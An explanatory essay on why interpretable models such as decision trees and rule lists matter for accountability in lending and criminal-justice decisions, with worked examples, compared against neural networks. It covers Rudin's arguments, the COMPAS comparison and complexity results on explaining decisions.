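# Decision trees, neural networks and human accountability for automated decisions

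## A refused mortgage and the terms needed to discuss it

Banks, employers, welfare agencies and courts use computer models, built from records of past cases, to estimate outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a defendant will offend again while on bail. A person can follow some of these models from start to finish, but no one can follow others, not even the people who built them. Many writers on the ethics and law of automated decisions argue that this difference matters for accountability, because it is hard to hold an organisation accountable for a decision it cannot explain.

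An early version of the argument appears in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2014) imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because it deliberately withheld applicants' race from the algorithm, and that it adopted the system partly for this reason. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been dropping steadily. In a test with ten genuine applicants whom a separate panel of human judges considered equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

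According to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whether anyone can find the cause depends on the kind of algorithm. With a complicated neural network, it may prove "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" race affects the results. A decision tree is much easier for a programmer to inspect, so an audit (a check of a model or its results for error, discrimination or breach of a rule) may reveal that the algorithm uses the addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in poor areas. Address would then be a proxy, an input that stands in for another, in this case race. The bank is fictional, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky present both outcomes only as possibilities.

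### Models, trees and networks

A model here is a calculation that turns facts about a case into an estimate or a recommendation. Each fact, such as the applicant's income, the size of the loan or the postcode, is an input feature. The calculation also contains settings, such as the income above which an applicant counts as a good risk. In machine learning, a program chooses these settings by going through past cases whose outcomes the bank already knows and adjusting the settings until the model's answers fit those outcomes well. This is called training. A trained model can therefore count an address against an applicant without anyone at the bank having decided that it should. If borrowers from certain districts defaulted more often in the old records, the trained settings will reflect that, and if most people in those districts are black, the bank will refuse black applicants disproportionately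 often.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the inputs. In a small tree for mortgages, the first question might be whether the applicant earns more than four times the yearly repayments. If they do, the next might be whether they have missed a payment in the past two years; if they don't, whether they have lived in any of a list of postcodes. Every path ends in "approve" or "refuse". The training program picks the questions, but anyone can then trace a refusal by following the applicant's answers down from the top, which takes a minute and no mathematics. Anyone reading the tree can also see that it includes a question about postcodes.

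A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights that are learned in training. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by their weights, adds them up and sends an adjusted total to the next layer, until the last layer produces a score. The postcode goes in with income and all the other inputs, and after a layer or two it has mixed with them, so there may be no single number that represents "once lived in a poor district". An auditor could print out every weight and learn little from them. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, collects complaints to this effect from engineers going back to the 1990s.

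The same post warns against judging a method's transparency by its name. A system of 200 logical rules may be more transparent than a probabilistic network of 200 nodes, but with 100,000 rules or nodes, it is far from obvious which is easier to understand. A decision tree with tens of thousands of branches is no use to a human reader either. An interpretable model is therefore one whose workings a person can follow from input to output, whatever its type. A small decision tree is the standard example.

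The pessimism about networks is now somewhat out of date. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), researchers had language models, the large neural networks behind chatbots, set interest rates for simulated loan applicants. They replaced any direct mention of race with the name of the applicant's university, then examined the networks' internal activity and found that the university name activated the same layers as an explicit statement of race. "Nearly impossible" is too strong for that result. But the researchers had chosen the stand-in for race, so they knew where to start, whereas the bank's auditor would have to work out which of many inputs was responsible.

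The optimism about trees also needs qualifying, because it assumes that a reader can find something in the model to blame. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) summarises research on mortgage data in which switching from a traditional underwriting model to a machine-learning one widened racial and ethnic disparities in credit outcomes. The research attributed this mainly to the new model's flexibility, which let it capture statistical relationships that a simpler model would miss, and not to any input resembling race. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a large US online lender, had access to every input in the lender's model and found a disparity in the opposite direction to the one in the story. The model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, who gained from the error, and overestimated the risk of lending to women. Adding race and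 gender to the model would correct this, but would also violate fair-lending law. The disparity came partly from what the model left out, which is harder for a reader to spot than a question about postcodes.

### Black boxes and explanations

People call a model a black box when they cannot inspect how it works. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Deep neural networks tend to be black boxes because they are so complicated. Her main example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting re-arrest that US courts used widely in parole and bail decisions. The COMPAS score did not account for how serious the current charge was, and Rudin thinks many judges may not have known this.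 If the formula had been open and simple, they could have seen the omission.

Secrecy and complexity also need different remedies. Even a simple decision tree is a black box to the applicant as long as the bank keeps it secret, but a court can fix that by ordering disclosure. If the bank used a complex neural network, the same order would produce a very large file of numbers that wouldn't by itself explain the refusal.

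When a model is a black box because of its complexity, its owner may offer an after-the-fact (or "post-hoc") explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method or text supplies once the model exists. This is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. An interpretable model doesn't need one. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, which is a stricter test than sounding plausible or even predicting the same results. Rudin gives the example of a re-arrest model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an imitation could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. It would then falsely give "because they are black" as the reason for a high score.

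Experts on both sides of the mortgage lawsuit could make this mistake. The applicant's expert could build an imitation of the bank's algorithm that uses race, which the algorithm never received. The bank's expert could build one that uses income and debt, although the algorithm relied on postcodes. Each imitation might fit the record of approvals and refusals fairly well, but the court could not learn from either what the algorithm had done.

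### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Even if the auditor finds the question about postcodes, the bank faces no consequences unless somebody is entitled to demand an answer from it. That entitlement is the core of the definition of accountability that most work on algorithms has borrowed from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which was about the institutions of the European Union, Bovens complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning. One party, the actor, must explain and justify its conduct to another, the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences as a result.

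The forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Consequences range from fines and civil remedies to bad publicity, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to apply pressure. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information.

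The lawsuit in the story meets every part of this definition. The bank is the actor and the court is the forum. The bank's assurance that its algorithm is blind to race is an account, the falling approval rate and the ten test applicants call that account into question, and an award of damages would be a consequence. All of this can happen even if no one can read the algorithm. The bank would still have to answer for its decisions, but it could not answer well. A bank that posted its decision tree on its website would be transparent, but Bovens denies that transparency alone amounts to accountability, since it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. *Accountability Capture* (2025) similarly treats the records that organisations keep about their algorithms as supporting accountability where they help someone give an account to a forum.

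Later authors have mostly kept the scheme and argued about who belongs in it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) counts the firms that develop and deploy AI systems among the actors, and courts, supervisors and auditors among the forums. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue that people harmed by blameworthy action almost always deserve a place in the forum, with the power to demand explanations. The mortgage story partly supports this argument, since a rejected applicant, not a regulator, made the bank answer.

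Moral responsibility, by contrast, means being open to praise or blame for an act or its outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) gives three conditions that most philosophical accounts share. The person's conduct must have a causal connection to the outcome, the person must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and the person must have acted freely. A loan officer who signs the refusals satisfies the causal condition, but she may not satisfy the knowledge condition if she had no means of learning that the score depended on postcodes. A responsibility gap arises when it seems someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody involved meets all three conditions.

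Philosophers disagree about how accountability relates to responsibility. According to *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021), one prominent view is that nobody can be accountable for something without also being responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds that people can be called to account for anything they are responsible for, but also for some things they are not, such as what their subordinate, pet or machine caused. Bovens's definition fits Nissenbaum's view better, since under it the head of a bank may owe the court an explanation for an algorithm that she did not choose and could not have understood.

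Finally, liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. People often confuse it with responsibility, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, but a party can have one without the other. Cooper and colleagues point out that the law may hold a party liable because it has the money to pay or is well placed to explain what happened, even if it did not directly cause the harm. A blameworthy party may also escape liability. In 1996, Nissenbaum warned of "ownership without liability", meaning that software companies sold their products while disclaiming responsibility for them in the terms of service.

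### From a readable model to someone who answers for it

Four parties recur in cases like the bank's. The developer builds the model, and may be an outside firm or a team within the bank. The deployer, here the bank, uses the model to make decisions about people. The human reviewer is the loan officer, who sees the output and may accept or override it, and the person judged is the applicant. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's site, uses "provider" where ethicists tend to write "developer". Each of the four knows different things. The developer can usually inspect the model but never meets the applicant, who knows her own circumstances but may never learn that a model was involved.

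The claim that readable models make people accountable runs through all of these parties, and it is really a chain of four claims:

1. A person can read the model.
2. Someone does read it.
3. That person, or someone they tell, acts on what they find.
4. Someone answers for the result to a forum that can question and sanction them.

Choosing a small decision tree over a neural network only makes it possible for someone to read the model. Reading it takes access, skill, time and a motive, and the same party seldom has all four. The applicant who was refused a mortgage has a motive to inspect the tree but no access to it. The bank's programmers could inspect it in an afternoon, but they have no complaint about it.

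Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe one obstacle to acting on a discovery. Even where a system has an override, they write, an official who will be personally blamed if an override goes wrong has a career incentive to let the machine's decision stand and blame the machine for any bad result. This can lead to overreliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong, and understanding the model better does not remove the incentive.

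Finding the postcode question also does not settle whether the bank did wrong. The bank may reply that district predicts default and that ignoring it would be imprudent. Somebody still has to decide whether that is an acceptable ground for refusing a mortgage, and reading the tree cannot answer that. Lechterman argues more generally that accountability serves mainly to verify compliance with principles people have already settled, and cannot supply those principles.

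The bank could also be held accountable without anyone being able to read its algorithm. The evidence against it in the story, the falling approval rate and the ten matched applicants, came from observing the algorithm's decisions and would have been the same if the algorithm had been a neural network. A court could find against the bank on that evidence and order it to stop. A readable model would also reveal the cause, which the bank needs to know to repair the system rather than just switch it off, and which the applicant may want to know for her own reasons.

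## What a decision tree shows, and what it costs in accuracy

A bank's programmers can read a small decision tree because a training program builds it one question at a time, and each question is about a single fact about the applicant. Building trees this way also limits how well they predict.

### How a program grows a tree

Take an imaginary bank with records of 100 past loans, 40 of which ended in default. A program that grows a tree starts with all 100 loans in one group and looks for the question that best separates the defaults from the repaid loans. To compare questions, it needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common one is Gini impurity. If a share *p* of the loans in a group defaulted, the impurity is

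1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)²

A group's Gini impurity is the chance that two loans picked at random from it, with the first put back before the second is picked, had different outcomes. It is 0 when every loan had the same outcome and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half defaulted. For the bank's 100 loans, it is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48.

One candidate question is whether the borrower had made late payments in the year before the loan. It divides the records like this:

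| Group | Loans | Defaults | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All loans | 100 | 40 | 0.48 |
| No late payments | 60 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Late payments | 40 | 28 | 0.42 |

To score the question, the program averages the impurity of the two new groups, weighting each by its size: 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.36. The question therefore lowers the impurity from 0.48 to 0.36. The program repeats this calculation for every other possible question, including every possible cut-off for a numerical input such as income. Suppose 18 of 50 homeowners and 22 of 50 tenants defaulted. Asking about home ownership would lower the impurity only to about 0.477, so the question about late payments is better.

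The program then treats each new group as it treated the first. Among the 40 borrowers with late payments, it might find that 30 had repayments above a third of their income, and that 26 of those defaulted, against 2 of the other 10. That question lowers the impurity within the group from 0.42 to about 0.25. If the program stops there, the tree has three end points, or leaves, and each leaf takes the more common outcome among its loans:

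- No late payments: approve (60 loans, 12 defaults).
- Late payments, but repayments of a third of income or less: approve (10 loans, 2 defaults).
- Late payments and repayments above a third of income: refuse (30 loans, 26 defaults).

On the old records, this tree is wrong about 18 loans. It would have approved 14 that defaulted and refused 4 good borrowers. Approving everyone would have been wrong about 40.

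The program never revises a choice. It picks the best question for the current group, even if a slightly worse first question would have led to much better ones later. CART, the classic program of this kind, dates from 1984. Rudin complains that such methods may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Searching through all possible trees would avoid this, but the search is NP-complete, as Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) note in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, so the computing time can become impractically long as the number of inputs grows.

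### What a reader can do with a small tree

An applicant who has paid late and whose repayments would take 40% of her income ends up in the third leaf. The path to that leaf gives the reason for her refusal, which is that she had late payments and the repayments exceed a third of her income. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) call this path the "direct reason" for a decision. Anyone else with the same two answers is guaranteed the same result, whatever their age, employer or address.

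If the bank publishes the tree, the applicant can work out the result before she applies. She can also see that the tree ignores her postcode, which the rejected applicant in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story couldn't check. She can dispute the cut-off too. The program chose a third of income because that figure divided the old loans most cleanly, but if few past borrowers had repayments between 30% and 40% of income, another figure might have fitted nearly as well. Four of the 30 borrowers in her leaf repaid their loans, which gives her some grounds for asking the bank to look at her case individually.

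A tree also makes it easy to find what would have changed the decision. Audemard and colleagues prove that a program can list every minimal set of changes that would reverse a tree's output, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. For this applicant, either a different payment history or a smaller loan would reverse the decision. She cannot undo her late payments, but she can ask to borrow less.

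A reader can also check a tree's inputs against the law. Veskoukis and Kalles (2025), in *Governance by Evidence*, did this for published studies that used decision trees. They collected 1,749 distinct inputs from the studies' abstracts and had a language model sort them into legal categories, with people checking samples of its work. The model classed 278 inputs as clinical health data and 179 as data about children, both of which are subject to privacy law. This check needs only a list of inputs, which the owner of a neural network could publish too, but a tree also shows how it uses each input.

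A path through the tree explains the model's decision, but not why people default. Late payments may accompany some other cause of default, such as irregular work. Rudin states that, in models built only to predict, an input's importance does not reflect a causal relationship with the outcome.

### Where reading gets harder

Each extra level of questions can double the number of leaves, so a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 of them. An applicant still has to answer only ten questions, and Rudin points out that even a model several pages long can give each person a short reason. But an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats everyone has to read and compare all 1,024 paths, and the tree may be too big for that. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold seven items in mind at once, give or take two.

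A short path can also mislead a reader about which facts mattered. In the bank's tree, the path to the second leaf has two conditions: the borrower paid late, and the repayments are a third of income or less. But the bank also approves everyone without late payments, so anyone with repayments that low gets the loan, and the first condition makes no difference.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found redundant conditions of this kind in most of the example trees they took from textbooks and surveys. In published trees from programs designed to produce the smallest accurate tree, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained at least one. One of these trees predicts reoffending from age, prior offences and juvenile crimes. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the path tests all three inputs. Yet the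 tree predicts reoffending for anyone aged 25 or under with two prior offences, whatever their juvenile record. Someone reading the path could conclude that a clean juvenile record had counted against the defendant.

Better training programs cannot always remove the problem. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who shows any one of five warning signs. A tree has to check the signs in some order, so an applicant who shows only the last one gets a path that lists the absence of the first four signs as well as the presence of the fifth, even though the fifth alone is enough for a refusal. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree for a rule of this form has such a path, and that the path gets longer as the number of signs grows.

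Izza and colleagues conclude that if being interpretable means giving short explanations, decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable". That definition is open to question. A path with a redundant condition is still faithful, since it correctly describes the steps the tree took. A program can easily shorten it by dropping one condition at a time and checking whether the remaining ones still rule out every path to the opposite result. Izza and colleagues found that this takes negligible time, and *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) had already given a quick test for whether a path contains any irrelevant conditions. A bank that sends applicants the raw path when it could send the shortened one is making a choice, and some applicants may waste effort on conditions that didn't affect the decision.

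Shortening a path can produce more than one reason, though. In a small tree for recognising a type of orchid, Audemard and colleagues show a path with four conditions that has two irreducible reasons, one with two conditions and one with three. In a tree for classifying images of handwritten digits, a single image had more than 482 billion irreducible reasons. Each is a correct reason for the output, so somebody has to decide which to give.

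Trees are also unstable, meaning that small changes to the training data can produce a very different tree. Suppose a question about overdrafts would have lowered the impurity of the bank's loans to 0.37, slightly worse than the 0.36 for late payments. A few different loans in the records could reverse that order. The tree would then start with overdrafts, and every question below could change too.

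Developers often combine many trees to reduce instability and improve accuracy. A random forest trains each tree on a different part of the data, then takes a vote or an average of their predictions. Gradient boosting trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026), these methods greatly improve performance but make the model harder to interpret.

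A model with 500 boosted trees of eight leaves each has 4,000 leaves, and it scores an applicant by adding up 500 numbers, one from each tree. Late payments might appear in 300 of those trees, raising the score in some and lowering it in others depending on the applicant's other answers. An auditor could read any one tree in a minute but would learn almost nothing about the decision, so the model's complexity makes it a black box.

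### COMPAS and a list of three rules

If a single tree is readable and 500 trees are not, it matters how much accuracy the extra complexity adds. The best-known test concerns COMPAS, the commercial re-arrest score, which by Rudin's count requires more than 130 inputs. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) compared COMPAS with a model short enough to fit on an index card.

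Their model is a rule list, which is a decision tree with only one branch that continues after each question. It predicts whether a defendant will be charged with a new crime within two years, and the first rule that fits decides the answer:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
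3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The list came from a program called CORELS, although it looks like a rule of thumb that someone made up. CORELS searches for the list that minimizes the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. Angelino and colleagues set the penalty at 0.005 for the main comparison, so an extra rule had to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point to be included.

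Unlike CART, CORELS is guaranteed to find the best list possible from the conditions available to it. About 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20", were available, enough to make more than 200 million different lists of four rules. CORELS does not have to check them all. The first matching rule settles a case, so later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones. If the first two rules already make too many mistakes for the list to beat the best complete list found so far, CORELS skips every list that starts with them. According to Rudin, it finished the search in under a minute.

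The data covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores before trial in 2013 or 2014. Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts, trained a rule list on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they counted 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Accuracy varied by nearly two percentage points from one test to another, so the two were about equally accurate. They also tried eight other methods, including random forests and a form of boosting, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

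Anyone who reads the list can challenge its rules. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will reoffend. It also predicts that a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences will reoffend, but not a 20-year-old woman with the same record, because the first rule covers only men and the second starts at age 21. A court might not accept a list that treats men and women differently. Finding faults like these in COMPAS would require access to its formula, which its owner keeps secret.

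The list does no better than COMPAS on race, however. Both were more likely to wrongly predict that black defendants would reoffend, and more likely to wrongly predict that white defendants would not. The list does not use race, and when the researchers let CORELS use it, none of the best lists included it. The researchers suggest that the gap may arise because the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. A reader can see that the list relies on age and prior offences, but would need the data to discover the gap.

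The ten training runs also show how instability can affect a particular defendant. Any two runs shared eight-ninths of their training data. Seven produced a list of three rules much like the one above, except that the second rule stopped at age 22. The other three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two priors would therefore get a "no" from seven lists and a "yes" from three, depending on which tenth of the records the researchers had set aside.

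Rudin also favours short models because they leave less room for typing errors. If 1% of entries are mistyped, the chance that a form with 130 entries has no errors is 0.99 to the power of 130, or about 27%, so nearly three forms in four contain at least one mistake. Rudin gives a more cautious figure of more than one in two. The rule list needs only age, sex and number of prior offences, so at the same error rate only about 3% of its forms would contain a mistake.

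The 1% rate is an assumption, and the calculation counts errors without weighing how much each one matters. One wrong answer out of 130 may barely move a COMPAS score, but typing 3 instead of 4 for a 30-year-old's prior offences would change the list's answer from "yes" to "no". People also make mistakes with short models. Angelino and colleagues mention another risk score, with nine factors and a public formula, that has been miscalculated in serious criminal trials. But defendants are much more likely to spot an error among three facts about themselves than among 130, and if the rules are public, they can show that the error changed the result.

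The comparison has some weaknesses as evidence that readable models are as accurate as black boxes. Reducing a ten-point score to "yes" or "no" discards information that a judge might use. CORELS learned its rules from records in the same county where it was tested, whereas experts designed COMPAS using surveys and their own knowledge. More importantly, Rudin herself believes that COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret, and would be interpretable if its owner published it. In that case, the tie with COMPAS is weak evidence about whether complex models are more accurate. The ties with random forests and boosting are better evidence.

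### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She makes this general claim mainly about structured data with meaningful features, which fit in a table with a column for each fact, such as income, age or number of prior offences. On such data, she writes, there is often no significant difference between complex methods, such as neural networks and boosted trees, and much simpler ones.

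One of her examples is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the US credit-scoring company, in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted an interpretable model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Another example comes from her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. The methods she tried differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about them. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, a benefit that a comparison on fixed data would miss.

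Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. A Rashomon set is all the models whose accuracy on a given dataset comes within a small margin, say one percentage point, of the most accurate model found. It is named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. When data is limited, the set may be very large, because there isn't enough data to tell which of many different models is right. If the set contains many different kinds of model, she argues, it probably contains a simple one.

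The Broward County results fit this argument, since ten very different methods were about equally accurate. But the argument concerns only what is likely. Rudin presents it as a theory and says she suspects, but does not claim to know, that large Rashomon sets are common. It doesn't explain how to find the simple model, which may take a hard search like the one CORELS performs. It is also weakest where the data contain a strong but complicated pattern, because then only complicated models may come close to the best accuracy.

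The argument also explains why trees are unstable. If many models are almost equally good, a small change in the data can change which one is chosen. Rudin considers this an advantage, because an expert can pick the most sensible of the equally accurate trees, though she acknowledges that other researchers disagree. This could help or harm the 24-year-old with two prior offences, because his prediction depends on who picks the tree and not on the data alone. That person could reasonably be required to justify the choice on grounds other than accuracy.

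Seet and colleagues are less optimistic about single trees, which they describe as highly interpretable but prone to overfitting, meaning that they learn chance patterns in the training data that do not hold for new cases. Citing earlier benchmark studies, they report that boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, and that some models combining trees with networks do better still but are less interpretable. TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained in advance on artificial tables, is also competitive on this kind of data, and it too is a black box. For a bank with ordinary customer records, the most accurate model may therefore well be a black box, whether or not it is a neural network.

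A more thorough search for the best tree may not close the gap. Schwartz and colleagues compared near-exhaustive search with two methods based on CART on 15 real data sets, and the three methods' error rates were within 0.6% of one another on average. They differed by up to 10.9% on some small data sets, but no method was consistently best. The trees could pass difficult cases to a black box, which may have hidden some of the differences. Still, the result suggests that when a single tree performs badly, the cause is often the limits of single trees rather than a poor search.

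Banks have other readable options. One is a scoring system, which adds or subtracts a few points for each fact about a person. Doctors have long used such systems to estimate risks. Another is an additive model, which draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a reader can see how much a given income adds to the score. The prize-winning model in the FICO competition was an additive model. Seet and colleagues agree that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially when the data set is small, although they lose accuracy when the effect of one input depends heavily on several others.

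Rudin and her critics are partly answering different questions. Benchmarks show which methods tend to be most accurate across many data sets, whereas a bank or court needs to know how much accuracy a readable model would lose on its own data. In Broward County, the loss was too small to measure. Elsewhere it might be two percentage points, or 200 more wrong decisions for every 10,000 applicants, and somebody would have to decide whether a readable model was worth that. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would at least measure the trade-off and make organisations try an interpretable model before rejecting it.

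### Images, free text and difficult cases

The accuracy gap between readable models and neural networks is clearest for images and free text. A decision tree tests one input at a time, and in a photograph each input is the brightness or colour of a single pixel. Whether the pixel in row 40, column 112 is dark doesn't help determine if an X-ray shows a tumour, because the tumour could be anywhere in the picture. Similarly, a tree that checks which words appear in a loan officer's notes could easily confuse "no longer behind on payments" with "behind on payments". Seet and colleagues say that testing one input at a time prevents trees from outperforming neural networks in image recognition and language processing.

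Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and that a short list of pixels would not be a useful explanation. She proposes building interpretability into the network, and describes one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. A person can see which parts the network matched, and those matches determine its answer. But the network also learned how to measure resemblance, and a person cannot follow that calculation from the pixels, so the network is only partly interpretable by the standard of a small decision tree.

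Schwartz and colleagues tried a different combination, also on photographs of birds. A neural network first converts each photograph into concepts that people understand, such as the colour of a wing, and a decision tree up to eight questions deep then identifies the species from those concepts. If the tree is likely to do badly on a photograph, the system passes it to a black box. The whole system was as accurate as one that used a second neural network in place of the tree, but the tree handled only 57% of the photographs. Even for those, a person can check how the tree used the concepts but not how the first network recognised them.

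A bank could use the same arrangement for loans, with a tree for straightforward applications and a black box for the rest. Applicants whose cases went to the black box could see why the tree had sent them there, since that decision also follows a readable path. But they would get no readable reason for the result, and they may well be the people with the most to dispute, since the tree sends the difficult cases there.

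## Why a neural network is hard to read

Even in a neural network small enough to work through by hand, no single weight is a reason for refusing anybody.

### One loan decision by hand

Suppose a bank's network takes three yes/no inputs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the applicant made late payments in the past year, whether the repayments would exceed a third of her income, and whether she lives in one of a list of postcodes. The inputs go to two units, A and B. Engineers call these hidden units because they lie between the inputs and the output. The table gives each unit's weights, along with a constant that the unit adds to its total:

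| | Late payments | Repayments above a third of income | Listed postcode | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Unit B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the total is negative, the unit replaces it with 0. This very common type of unit is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network then doubles A's result and subtracts B's to get a risk score. The bank refuses anyone who scores 3 or more.

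One applicant has made late payments, would spend a quarter of her income on repayments and lives in a listed postcode, so her inputs are 1, 0 and 1. Unit A's total is 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2, and unit B's is −1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 0. Her score is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, so the bank refuses her.

The effect of her postcode depends on her other inputs, so the weights alone do not show whether it counted against her. Postcode has a weight of 1 in both units, but a higher result from A raises the score and a higher result from B lowers it. With late payments and low repayments, living in a listed postcode adds 2 to the score. With no late payments and low repayments, it subtracts 1, because A still gives 0 and only B's result rises.

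Three yes/no inputs allow only eight different applicants, so an auditor could simply calculate all the scores:

| Late payments | High repayments | Listed postcode | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 | Approve |
| No | No | Yes | −1 | Approve |
| No | Yes | No | −1 | Approve |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0 | Approve |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | Approve |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4 | Refuse |
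| Yes | Yes | No | 4 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | Refuse |

The bank refuses people with late payments if they also have high repayments or live in a listed postcode. A tree with four leaves could apply the same rule. The applicant's postcode made the difference, since anyone with the same record and an unlisted postcode would have scored 2 and got the loan.

The network would still differ from the tree because it gives a score rather than only a decision, and the bank might also use that score to set interest rates. Kumar (2026) proves in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* that networks with one hidden layer can reproduce a tree's decisions when a cut-off is applied to their scores, even if the scores are not close to the tree's output. Two models that approve the same people may therefore treat them differently in other ways.

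### How the difficulty grows

Each extra yes/no input doubles the number of possible applicants, so 50 inputs allow about 1.1 quadrillion, far too many to list. A modest network with 50 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units each also has 15,301 weights and constants to read.

In a large network, training can also spread one fact over hundreds of units, each of which carries parts of other facts. Training adjusts the weights only to improve the final answers, so nothing keeps income in one unit and postcode in another. Because a ReLU unit outputs 0 for some applicants and not for others, a weight that decides one applicant's case may have no effect on another's.

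### How hard it is to answer questions about a decision

It may seem obvious that trees are easier to understand than networks, but it is hard to prove without a definition of "easier". Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed one based on the amount of computing needed to answer particular questions about a decision. They chose three main questions, which the refused applicant in the example might ask:

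- **Smallest change:** How few inputs would have to change to reverse the decision? In her case the answer is one, either her payment record or her postcode.
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** What is the smallest set of her inputs that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? Late payments and a listed postcode together guarantee a refusal, but neither does alone.
- **Counting completions:** If only some inputs are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? For people with late payments, it is one of the four possible combinations.

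They also considered the simpler task of checking whether a proposed set of inputs is a sufficient reason. They compared three classes of model, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. The first is networks of ReLU units. The second is a class of tree-like models that includes ordinary decision trees but also allows branches to rejoin. The third is linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off, as a points-based scoring system does.

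| Question | Tree-like models | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists generally consider manageable. A program can quickly confirm a "yes" to an NP-complete question if given the solution, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For a coNP-complete question, a program can quickly confirm a "no" if given a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are probably harder than either, and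 #P-complete questions, which ask for the number of solutions, are probably harder still.

Suppose a refused applicant has answered 50 yes/no questions and wants to know whether changing five or fewer answers would have got her the loan. An expert who tests the network by trying every such change would have to run it about 2.4 million times. With a tree of eight leaves, the expert has at most eight paths to check. For each path that ends in approval, the expert counts the conditions the applicant fails. The lowest count is the smallest number of answers she would have had to change.

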